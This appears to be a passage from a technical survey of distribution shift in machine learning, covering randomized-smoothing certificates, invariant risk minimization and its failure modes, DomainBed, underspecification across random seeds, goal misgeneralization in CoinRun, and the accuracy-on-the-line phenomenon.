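where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Distance here means the square root of the summed squares of all the changes in value, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1. *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) applies the same method to networks that mark out regions in medical images.

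The formula comes from the geometry of the noisy copies, which form a Gaussian cloud centred on the image. Changing the image moves the whole cloud. The winning label loses its share fastest if all the copies with that label lie on one side of a flat boundary and the cloud moves straight towards the other side. If the label's side holds a share $p$ of the cloud, the boundary is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the centre, so the centre must move that far before the label's share can fall to one half.

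With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the certified radius is $0.5 \times 2.33 = 1.16$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Brightening each by one grey level, a change hardly anyone could see, moves the image by $\sqrt{150{,}528}/255 = 1.52$, so the certificate does not cover it.

The same radius does cover a drastic change to one pixel. In the red-pixel example, turning the corner pixel from red to yellow raises its green value from 0 to 1 and changes nothing else, so the distance between the two images is exactly 1. If the smoothed classifier labels a red-pixel photograph "cat" with $p = 0.99$, it provably still answers "cat" when the pixel is yellow, even though the yellow-pixel image is outside the support of the training distribution.

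A network that had learned the switching rule would not get this certificate. Suppose it recognises the animal perfectly and treats the pixel as yellow whenever the green value exceeds ½. With $\sigma = 0.5$, noise pushes a red pixel over that threshold 16% of the time, so $p$ is 84% and the certified radius is 0.5, exactly the distance to the threshold. The certificate therefore shows which rule the smoothed classifier follows for this photograph, but not whether that rule is right. In the switching world, the classifier provably gets the photograph with the 1.16 certificate wrong after the pixel changes.

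Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a large network, so the procedure estimates it from random noisy copies. As *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) explains, the certificate therefore holds with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%, and the procedure may abstain. If 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 99.993%, which gives a radius of 1.9 for $\sigma = 0.5$. Doubling that radius without changing the noise would take about 500 trillion copies. Increasing the noise to get a larger radius takes less computation, but it also hides details the network needs. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several negative results that point to an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness for smoothed classifiers.

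One advantage of the method is that it scales to large images. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) reports a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for changes of length less than 127/255, or about 0.5. A change of that length, spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each pixel value by about a third of a grey level. At the time, no other certified defence had proved feasible on full-resolution ImageNet.

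### From single images to whole distributions

Certificates for single images also imply a guarantee for a family of distributions. The network in the first row of the table has a certified accuracy of 66.04% on 10,000 test photographs. If its designers fixed it before the test, Hoeffding's inequality implies at 95% confidence that it has a certificate and the right answer for at least 64.6% of new photographs from the training distribution. If something then alters each photograph by at most 2 levels per value before the network receives it, the error is at most 35.4% whatever the alterations are, even if none of the altered photographs could have come from the training distribution. The only further assumption is that the alterations do not change the correct labels.

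A limit $\rho$ on the Wasserstein distance is more flexible, because it restricts only the average distance that examples move. At most a share $\rho/r$ of the photographs can move by $r$ or more, since otherwise the average would exceed $\rho$. The error in use is at most the share of photographs without a certificate of radius $r$, plus $\rho/r$. For the smoothed ImageNet classifier, 51% of photographs lack a certificate at $r = 0.5$. With $\rho = 0.05$, up to 10% could move that far, so the bound is about 61%. An average distance of 0.05 is equivalent to brightening every photograph by a thirtieth of a grey level.

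Another route uses the sensitivity of the loss. If moving an input by a distance $d$ never changes the loss by more than $L\,d$, then

$$R_Q \le R_P + L\rho.$$

For an ordinary deep network, the provable $L$ may be very large. If each of ten layers can at most double distances, multiplying these limits gives $L = 1{,}024$, and a $\rho$ of 0.001 then adds about 100 percentage points to the bound on expected loss. Smoothing keeps $L$ small for a network of any size. If the loss is the share of noisy copies that the network misclassifies, $L$ is at most $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, or 0.80 for $\sigma = 0.5$. With $\rho = 0.1$, the expected loss rises by at most 8 percentage points.

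Other distances give guarantees against other shifts. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. If two distributions of labelled examples are 5% apart by this measure, a network's error can rise by at most 5 percentage points, however sensitive the network is. But if every photograph in use has a yellow corner pixel and none did in training, the total variation distance is 100% and the bound is vacuous. The Wasserstein distance for the same change is only 1, so with $\sigma = 0.5$ the sensitivity bound allows the error to rise by up to 80 percentage points, which is not vacuous but is of little use.

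All these bounds need a number for the distance. Designers can choose one and hope the real shift stays within it, or they can estimate it from inputs collected in use. A modest visible change can be very large by these measures. For example, brightening a photograph by ten grey levels moves it by about 15, more than ten times the 1.16 radius above.

### A theorem that leaves out the labels

In their February 2026 preprint *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues aim for a bound whose terms can all be computed. They use the sensitivity bound with $L$ taken from a verifier, and assume covariate shift and a Wasserstein distance of at most $\rho$ between the two input distributions. They state that, under these assumptions, $R_Q \le R_P + L\rho$. This would avoid the joint error $\lambda$, the term in the domain-adaptation bound that depends on unknown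 labels.

The theorem is false as stated. In one counterexample, the input is a number whose correct answer is 0 below ½ and 1 from ½ upwards. In training, 99% of the inputs are 0.49 and 1% are 0.51. In use, all of them are 0.51. The correct answer for each input stays the same, so this is a covariate shift, and the inputs have moved by less than 0.02 on average. A predictor that always outputs 0 is wrong on 1% of inputs in training and on 100% in use. Its output never changes, so $L$ is 0 and the theorem would limit its error in use to 1%.

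The proof goes wrong when it compares the expected loss at two inputs, $x$ and $x'$. It uses the labels for $x$ at both, although covariate shift allows $x'$ to have different labels. The bound becomes valid if each label stays with its example as the input moves, as in the previous bounds, or if $L$ also accounts for how fast the correct answers change between inputs. Either repair assumes something about the task that the preprint tried to do without, and training data cannot confirm that assumption for inputs they do not cover.

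Other parts of the preprint do not depend on this step. Gokavarapu and colleagues point out that a failed search for errors proves nothing by itself. If errors occupy a millionth of a region, 10,000 random trials will miss them all 99% of the time. They also show that verification is easy for models whose output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, if each function only rises or only falls. The largest and smallest outputs over a box of inputs then occur at its corners, so a verifier only has to evaluate each function at the two ends of its input's range. Ordinary deep networks do not have this form, and the preprint contains no experiments with trained networks.

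### Choosing networks that agree

Verifiers can also help choose between networks when nobody has a formula for the correct answer. One group of researchers expected good networks to resemble one another and bad ones to fail in different ways. They trained several networks on the same data from different random starting weights. For each pair, they joined the two networks into one and used a verifier to find the largest difference between their outputs anywhere in a chosen region, including parts far outside the training data. They discarded the quarter of the networks that disagreed most with the rest, and repeated this until the remaining networks agreed about equally well.

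In one test, 16 networks learned to balance a pole on a cart, on a platform that extended 2.4 units to either side of the centre. All 16 did well there, but 11 did poorly on a longer, shifted platform. The procedure, run on a region that extended 10 units to either side, kept three networks, all of them good. In a second test, nine of 16 controllers for internet traffic failed under unfamiliar congestion, and the procedure kept three good ones. In a third test, networks learned to add two of their ten inputs from values between −10 and 10, and the region ran from −1,000 to 1,000. The researchers picked the five best and five worst of 50 networks, and the procedure again kept only good ones.

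Replacing the verifier with a faster search for disagreements sometimes left bad networks in the final set, because the search missed the largest differences. But the verifier's proofs were slow, even though the networks were small. Checking the traffic controllers took 24,000 queries, 12 of which were still unfinished after 12 hours.

The verifier proves that two networks differ by at most a certain amount on every input in the region, so the bound holds for any distribution over that region. It does not prove that either network is right, because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, as Rocha and colleagues' six networks for $\sin(x^2+y^2)$ mostly did outside the training range. The selection method is therefore a heuristic that has worked well on a handful of tasks.

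### Verifying against a model of the world

The ACAS Xu proofs cover only the network's advice, but people want to know whether the aircraft will collide. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a framework for proofs about such consequences. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier must then prove that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least bound the probability that it fails to. For a drone, the world model would include the equations of flight, sensor errors and the ways an intruding aircraft might manoeuvre.

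Small examples of this arrangement exist for cameras. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A generative network produces the camera image from the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings. Joining the two networks gives a single network with four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. The benchmark has 60 questions about whether this network's output stays close to a simpler, piecewise linear description of the controller. Nine tools settled all 60, with 59 proofs and one counterexample.

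The world model may itself be wrong in new conditions. If the taxiway generator learned from images of dry tarmac, a proof about its images does not cover the glare from a wet surface. The generator is also a trained network, so it can fail outside its training distribution just as the controller can. The chance that the model is wrong can easily exceed the chance of failure that the proof allows. Suppose a proof limits the chance of failure to one in a million if the model is right, but the model has a 1% chance of being wrong in a way that matters. The overall chance of failure could then be slightly more than 1%.

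Supporters of the approach reply that a world model can describe a broad set of possibilities rather than predict exactly what will happen, and the proof then covers all of them. For example, the model might allow an intruder to turn in any way up to some maximum rate. Engineers can inspect and test such an assumption separately, which is much harder when it is hidden in millions of weights. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with events as they happen, and hand control to a simpler backup system when they conflict.

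For aircraft this reply is fairly convincing, because physics limits how fast an intruder can turn, and radar can measure the turn. It is weaker where nobody can list the possibilities, such as the objects that might appear in front of a runway camera. A model that allows more possibilities also makes the proof harder, and there may be no useful controller that meets the requirements under that model. The monitor must notice a conflict early enough for the backup to act. If it has to recognise unfamiliar images to do that, it is an OOD detector, and the impossibility results for such detectors apply to it.

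## Coloured digits and training across several environments

Verification requires somebody to describe the region of inputs or the world model. Some researchers hope to get the missing assumption from the training data instead, by collecting it from several sources. In the red-pixel example, sources with different corner pixels would expose the switching rule. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a training method. The method treats each source, such as a hospital or a camera, as a separate environment, so it needs a record of where each example came from. Developers usually shuffle such data together, which loses the information about what varies between sources.

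### A task in which colour beats shape

Their best-known test, Coloured MNIST, starts from a standard collection of grey handwritten digits. They label the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flip a random quarter of the labels. Next, they colour each image red or green. In the two training environments, red usually goes with label 1 and green with label 0, and the test environment reverses this pattern.

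| Environment | Label matches digit shape | Label matches colour |
|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 75% | 80% |
| Second training environment | 75% | 90% |
| Test environment | 75% | 10% |

Colour is a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the label in training but not in general. Ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation) pools the images from both environments and minimises the average error. If the environments are equally large, colour is right for 85% of the pooled images. When shape and colour predict different labels, colour is right 65% of the time, so the rule with the lowest error uses only colour. That rule is right for only 10% of the test images.

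More training images would only confirm that colour is the better predictor. Minimising the error in the worst training environment doesn't help either, because colour is at least 80% accurate in every training environment, while shape is only 75% accurate. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, such worst-case training amounts to minimising some weighted average of the environments' errors. Colour predicts better than shape under every weighting of the two training environments.

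Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment, averaged over ten runs. Training accuracy exceeded 85% presumably because the network also memorised some individual images.

### The invariance objective

In the training data, colour differs from shape in that its reliability changes between environments. A network that uses only colour should give a red image an 80% chance of having label 1 in the first environment and 90% in the second. A network that uses only shape should assign its predicted label a probability of 75% in both.

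Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses this difference. It divides the network into a representation $\Phi$, which turns an image into features, and a final classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. It then solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

It minimises total error over representations for which the same final classifier is the best possible in every training environment. Minimising error is necessary because a representation that outputs only zeros can also meet the constraint.

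The loss has to score probabilities. If it counted only mistakes, the rule "red means 1" would be the best use of colour in both training environments, so colour would pass the test.

The exact problem is very hard to solve, because checking each candidate representation means training a classifier in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore let $\Phi$ output the final score, fix $w$ at 1, and minimise

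$$\sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 \Big].$$

The second term penalizes the network for being over- or underconfident in any environment. It is large if scaling all the scores up or down slightly would reduce the loss there. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty.

On Coloured MNIST, a colour rule that is 85% confident everywhere is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second. Its total logarithmic loss is 0.28 lower than the shape rule's, but its penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ is 0.015, while the shape rule's is 0. The shape rule therefore has the lower penalised loss only if $\lambda$ is above about 19. Researchers have to choose $\lambda$, and the choice turned out to matter a great deal.

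With IRM, accuracy fell to 70.8% in the training environments and rose to 66.9% in the test environment. A network trained on greyscale images, and so unable to use colour, reached 73.0% in the test environment. No rule based on shape alone could exceed 75% on average.

### Why causes should be invariant

The argument for expecting an invariant rule to work in new environments comes from the study of causation. Suppose that $X_1$ is a patient's exposure to a toxin, $Y$ is the severity of the resulting illness and $X_2$ is a blood test that responds to the illness. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues (the medical reading is ours), $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$ and

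$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise of variance } \sigma^2, \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise of variance } 1.$$

The training environments have $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$. The best linear prediction of $Y$ from both variables is $0.09X_1+0.91X_2$ in the first and $0.05X_1+0.95X_2$ in the second, so ordinary training relies almost entirely on the blood test, $X_2$. If the testing machine later breaks and reports one million for every patient, the prediction is off by more than 900,000. The best prediction from $X_1$ alone is $X_1$ in both environments, and the broken machine does not affect it.

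In general, a new environment may change anything except the average value of the outcome $Y$ for given direct causes, provided the noise in $Y$ stays within a finite range. The rule that uses only the direct causes of $Y$ has the smallest worst-case error over all such environments, and it is also the rule that stays invariant across them. In Coloured MNIST, the digit determines the label (with some noise) and the label determines the colour, so shape is a cause of the label and colour is an effect.

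In real tasks, the causal relation between input and label varies. When people label photographs by looking at them, the image causes the label, and the relation between the two is often stable enough for ordinary training to work. When an X-ray is labelled with the result of a later biopsy, the tumour causes both the image and the label.

The whole argument also needs invariance across all environments, whereas the method can only check the ones it trained on.

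### How many environments the linear case needs

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for linear problems, a rule that is invariant across enough sufficiently varied training environments is invariant everywhere. If the input has $d$ numbers and the representation keeps $r$ independent weighted sums of them, more than $d-r+d/r$ such environments are enough. For $d=100$ and $r=10$, that means more than 100 environments. The researchers could not prove a non-linear version.

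Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found exactly when the linear method succeeds in a simple model of classification. Each label produces invariant features, whose distribution is the same everywhere, and $d_e$ environmental features, whose averages and spread depend on the environment. All are Gaussian, and the learner sees them mixed together. The learner has unlimited data from each of $E$ environments, so small samples don't affect the results. If $E > d_e$, the solution of the IRM problem uses only the invariant features. If $E \le d_e$ and the environments' averages are linearly independent, the solution relies on environmental features.

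An example with two environmental features and two environments shows why. Suppose that for one label the features average 1 and 3 in the first environment and 3 and 1 in the second, with opposite signs for the other label and the same noise throughout. Each feature is more reliable in one environment than in the other, so IRM leaves out either feature when it is considered alone. But their sum averages 4 for that label in both environments, and the best classifier for the sum is the same in both. Adding the sum to the invariant features lowers the training error, so IRM includes it. In a new environment where the averages for that label are −1 and −3, the sum points to the wrong label.

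In a third environment with averages of 2 and 5, the sum would average 7, which would show that it varies between environments. Each new environment rules out one such combination, so the number of environments needed grows with the number of environmental features. By this count, Coloured MNIST is an easy case because it has two environments and only one spurious feature, whereas a photograph could have hundreds. However, the digits in Coloured MNIST are not Gaussian and the network is not linear.

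The damage can be large. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that, with too few environments, a rule that uses only environmental features can satisfy the constraint and make fewer training errors than the best invariant rule.

### A network that passes the test and switches elsewhere

For non-linear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a representation that appears invariant in training but isn't. In the space of environmental features, they draw a ball around the centre of each training environment, large enough to hold nearly all of that environment's examples. The network uses only the invariant features inside these balls, but outside them it uses all the features, as an ordinarily trained network would.

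Since almost no training example lies outside the balls, the IRM penalty is close to zero. If the noise has variance 1, the share of training examples outside is at most

$$p_\epsilon = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{8}\, d_e \min\{\epsilon-1,\,(\epsilon-1)^2\}\right),$$

where $\epsilon>1$ sets the size of the balls. With 200 environmental features and $\epsilon=2$, it is about one in 70 billion, so no realistic data set would contain an example that separates this network from a truly invariant one.

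In a new environment, almost no inputs may fall inside the balls. Suppose there are ten training environments and the same 200 features, and the new centre is about 4.4 times as far from each old centre, and from that centre's mirror image (which belongs to the other label), as a typical example is from its own centre. The network then behaves like an ordinarily trained one on more than 99.9% of inputs. If the environmental features also reverse their relation to the label strongly enough, the network is wrong more than 97% of the time.

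This is another form of the switching rule from the red-pixel example. The theorem proves that such a network exists and that the IRM objective hardly penalises it, but not that training would find it. In Coloured MNIST, training evidently found something better. But because the bad solution exists, a low value of the objective doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a new environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to several later variants of IRM. They add that the guarantee does hold if the training environments roughly cover the space of possible environments, but that ordinary training should then do just as well.

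### Why the right features are not enough for classification

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) proved in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that no method can guarantee success in linear classification without much stronger restrictions on the shift than linear regression needs. As Deng and Jia (2022) restate the theorem in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, every deterministic algorithm fails when the invariant features in training stay within a bounded region and never fall on the true boundary between the classes, and new environments may move those features anywhere.

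The problem remains even if the learner receives only the invariant features. Suppose there are two, and in training the first is 2 for one class and −2 for the other, while the second lies between −1 and 1. The true rule could be "the first feature is positive" or "the sum of the features is positive", since both fit every training example. The rules disagree in a new environment where the features are 1 and −5, and the training data don't determine which is right. In linear regression, by contrast, the outputs are quantities rather than classes, so enough varied examples determine the whole function.

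Ahuja and colleagues restored the guarantee by assuming support overlap, which means that every value the invariant features take in use also occurred in training. The spurious features can still take new values. For a cow classifier, the guarantee would then cover images of cows on a beach even if training included none, but it would not cover cows of a new shape.

Even with this assumption, invariance alone can fail when the invariant features fully determine the label. Suppose that shape is 2 or −2 and its sign is the label, while colour is 1 or −1 at random. The score "shape plus half of colour" always has the right sign in every training environment, so it meets the invariance constraint if we count only mistakes. If colour later becomes −10, a shape of 2 gets a score of −3, which has the wrong sign.

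Ahuja and colleagues therefore add an information bottleneck, which selects the representation with the lowest entropy (roughly, the least information) among invariant ones with low error. Here shape alone carries one bit and the mixed score carries two, so the bottleneck removes colour. They prove that this fixes key failures of IRM and still works where IRM already succeeded.

Deng and Jia found cases in which the repaired method still fails. In one, a spurious feature is −1 for label 0 and 1 for label 1 in the first training environment, and −0.5 and 0.5 in the second. Its sign predicts every training label, so invariance does not exclude it. Because the invariant feature takes six values, it has more entropy, and the bottleneck therefore favours the spurious feature. The spurious feature's sign is reversed in use, which makes the resulting rule wrong on every input. Coloured MNIST avoids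 this failure only because colour is unreliable to different degrees in its two training environments. If colour had matched the label perfectly in both, comparing them would not have shown that it was spurious.

They also weaken support overlap, requiring only that every linear rule with the lowest error on the invariant features in training also has the lowest error in each new environment. They claim a guarantee for their own method under this condition, even with a single training environment. But the method requires counterfactual inference, which means working out what would have happened if some feature of an example had been different, and an ordinary data set does not contain that information.

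### DomainBed

These results leave open whether methods such as IRM help in practice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four researchers who introduced IRM, set out to compare these methods fairly in their 2020 paper *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Their test suite, DomainBed, included nine training methods, among them ordinary training and IRM, and seven collections of images, each divided into several environments. They hid one environment at a time, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the hidden one. They tried 20 random choices of settings such as $\lambda$ for each method and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

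When the researchers chose settings by accuracy on held-back images from the training environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0% and IRM 66.0%. The best method, which matches the averages and correlations of features across environments, reached 67.2%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average under any of the three ways of choosing settings. Ordinary training also beat the best previously published results on four collections. The researchers attributed this to a larger network, stronger random alterations of the training images, careful tuning and, in one case, more data. They note that competing methods might gain from the same improvements.

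The results for the reversed-colour environment of Coloured MNIST show how much depends on the choice of settings:

| Settings chosen by accuracy on | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back images from the training environments | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| A training environment left out in turn | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Images from the test environment | 30.0% | 65.2% |

IRM's advantage appeared only when the researchers chose $\lambda$ using labelled images from the supposedly unknown environment. Choosing it by accuracy in the training environments favours networks that use colour, so the chosen value is too small to matter. Holding out one of the two training environments leaves only one to train on, and invariance across a single environment is no constraint. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. The problem is more serious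 for a guarantee, because the choice that made IRM work used information that nobody would have before deployment.

The averages are weaker evidence about invariance than they seem, because in every collection except Coloured MNIST the environment changes how the images look but probably not how they relate to their labels. Ordinary training therefore had no comparable misleading cue to learn. The comparison is also six years old and mostly used ResNet-50s, which have about 25 million weights each, so its rankings may not hold for today's large pretrained models. Those models would be harder to test, because a network pretrained on images from across the internet has probably already seen cartoons and sketches, and withholding them from the final stage of training would not make them unfamiliar.

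### What somebody would have to know about the environments

Engineers who want a guarantee for a medical-scan classifier trained on data from 50 hospitals would have to know that the signs of disease relate to the diagnosis in the same way in every hospital that will use the classifier. Data from the 50 hospitals could refute this, for instance if two of them gave different diagnoses for the same signs, but could not confirm it for a new hospital.

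They would also need a limit on how many ways hospitals can differ. In the linear model, 50 sufficiently varied environments are enough for at most 49 environmental features, and we know of no way to count such features in a scan. Each feature's relation to the diagnosis must also vary among the 50 hospitals. If every hospital stamped a mark on the scans of patients it had already diagnosed, the mark would predict the label perfectly everywhere, and comparing hospitals would not expose it. The signs of disease in new patients would also have to fall within the range seen in training, or at least where all the rules that fit the training data make the same predictions.

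Even this would not rule out a switch like the one Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed in a deep network, unless the 50 hospitals roughly covered all possible ones. The alternative is to show that the particular network contains no such switch. The evidence would have to come from its weights, because the network would behave the same in the 50 hospitals with or without the switch.

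## Models with equal test scores that behave differently in use

Before releasing a deep network, developers usually rely mainly on a good score on held-out data, and they seldom prove anything about the network itself. But many different networks can have the same score, and they may behave very differently once the inputs change.

### Fifty networks that differ only in their random seed

Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. A number called the random seed determines both, and developers usually choose it arbitrarily. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied the effects of this choice in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data.

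One of their simpler examples is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference. A growth rate of 0.1 per day fits $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 5$ as well as it fits $\beta = 0.15$ with $D = 20$. By our calculation, infections peak at about 6% of the population in the first case and 30% in the second. In the researchers' simulations, the initial guess for $D$ determined which pair the fitting procedure found.

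They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the test images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. If those scores follow a bell curve, about one network in 20 falls outside the range from 15% to 24%. Scores varied less under other changes to the images. On brightened images, the standard deviation was 0.3 points.

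Choosing the network with the best standard score would not reliably have found the one that is most accurate on pixelated images. For every type of corruption tested, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between the standard score and the score on corrupted images included zero, though 50 networks may be too few to detect a weak correlation. A larger model, pretrained on about 300 million images, did much better on average, with 86.2% on the standard test and 46.2% on low-contrast images. Across 30 copies of it, the standard deviations were 0.09 and 1.9 points, so even with the extra data and size, copies with nearly equal standard scores still differed on low-contrast images. Both models are now old, and the spreads may be different in current ones.

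In the medical example, ten networks were trained to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They differed only in their random starting values for the last stage of training. Their performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test. The new camera type supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test, so chance alone would add some variation, but the difference was still statistically significant after allowing for the sample sizes ($z = 2.47$, $p = 0.007$). Calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual frequencies, was also nearly identical for two of the networks on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different on the new one.

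A network that works better with the new camera may have the same standard test score, so requiring better performance with that camera need not reduce accuracy. In Coloured MNIST, by contrast, a network had to give up training accuracy to avoid using colour. D'Amour and colleagues found a sign that such a requirement need not reduce accuracy in networks that predict kidney injury from hospital records. The networks relied to varying degrees on the time of day when staff ordered laboratory tests, yet a version trained without the time scored just as well. Developers can add such a requirement only if they know which cue the network should not rely on.

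### An agent that kept its skill and ignored the coin

A network can also stay competent on unfamiliar inputs but pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well trained agents handle new levels. The agent is a network that chooses each move based on the pixels on the screen. It starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns it 10 points. Nothing else earns points. In training, the coin was always at the far right, beside a wall.

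The agent learned to finish new levels reliably. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Collecting the coin and going right had earned the same reward on every training level, so researchers could not have distinguished the two goals by testing the agent on new levels of that kind. The two goals are like the plain rule and the switching rule in the red-pixel example.

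A follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), shows how a single success rate can suggest that an agent has partly learned to seek a goal when it has not. An agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.13% of the time, but it did not seek the coin out and often ran into it on its way right. A baseline agent got the coin 55.50% of the time, and the trained agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

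Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. These fixes were simple, but someone had to realise that the coin's position needed to vary. The original levels already varied in layout and difficulty, which had not helped. In a similar maze game, where the reward was cheese near the top right corner, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

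In another test, researchers made the end wall permeable to see whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the right or for the wall. The agent ran through the wall in all 114 attempts that reached it. Yet the critic, the part of the trained system that estimates future reward, gave its highest value just before the wall. Anyone who treated the critic as a record of the agent's goal would have predicted that the agent would stop there.

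### Accuracy that improves on both distributions

Equal scores do not always conceal such large differences. In many experiments, a network's score on the standard test predicts its score on shifted data remarkably well. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to deep networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. On many pairs of data sets, the points lay close to a line of the form

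$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy under } Q) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy under } P) + b,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse normal function from randomised smoothing. If $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0$, a model with 95% accuracy under $P$ has about 87.5% under $Q$, and one with 99% has about 94.8%. Accuracy falls, but by a predictable amount. The bounds from domain adaptation can only limit the gap between the two accuracies, so they do not explain a line like this.

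| Training data | Shifted data | Fit of the line ($R^2$) | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour photographs, 10 classes | New test set built in the same way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | New test set built in the same way | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Cameras at new sites | 0.881 | 66 |
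| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras at new sites | 0.536 | 63 |

On the small colour photographs, changing the network size, training time or number of training examples moved a model along the line but hardly ever off it. This fits DomainBed's finding that special training methods rarely beat ordinary training by much. It also explains why developers are often right to expect a more accurate model to do better on other data too.

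Miller and colleagues derived such a line for a simple case. Suppose that the label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$, and that inputs form a Gaussian cloud of spread $\sigma$ around $y\mu$. A linear classifier with a weight vector $\theta$ of length 1 is right with probability $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$. In use, the vector $\mu$ changes to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and the spread becomes $\gamma\sigma$. Then

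$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_Q) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_P) + \frac{\beta\,\theta\cdot\Delta}{\gamma\sigma}.$$

In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed $\theta$, so the last term is close to zero. With 100,000 dimensions and $\beta=\gamma=\sigma=1$, the term is below 0.009 with 95% probability. Every classifier therefore lies close to a line of slope $\alpha/\gamma$.

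The direction of the shift must not depend on the classifier. If $\alpha$ is also 1, a shift in a random direction leaves a 95% accurate classifier at about 95%. An adversary who knows $\theta$ can reduce the accuracy to 74% with a shift of the same size by pointing $\Delta$ directly against $\theta$.

### Shifts that break the pattern

The clearest exception that Miller and colleagues found was in detecting tumour tissue in microscope images. The shifted data came from a hospital absent from training, which had its own staining and imaging methods. Among models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. Strong random alterations of the training images reduced this variation but did not remove it.

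Even the type of noise can matter. $R^2$ fell to 0.44 when the researchers added ordinary Gaussian noise to the small colour photographs, but it was 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs. Their Gaussian model predicts this contrast, though it does not predict in general which real shifts will produce a line.

Later work found cases in which the relation bends or reverses. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, reported several real data sets on which the models that did best on shifted data were not the most accurate on familiar data. Choosing a model by its standard score, as most developers do, would have discarded them. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identified one cause. If some training labels are wrong, a model can fit them by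 using features that have nothing to do with the task. This does little harm until those features shift, and then the models that fitted the training data best may do worst. They proved a lower bound on the resulting error for linear classifiers.

Researchers have also tried to find the line without labels from the new distribution. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) observed that the rate at which pairs of networks agree often follows the same line as their accuracy. Measuring agreement requires only unlabelled inputs, so researchers can use it to estimate accuracy after a shift. But *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that when the training data contain a spurious feature, both relations become crescents, with the agreement crescent above the accuracy one. An estimate from agreement would then tend to be too high. The method works least well when two networks make the same mistake, which can't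 be detected from the unlabelled data.

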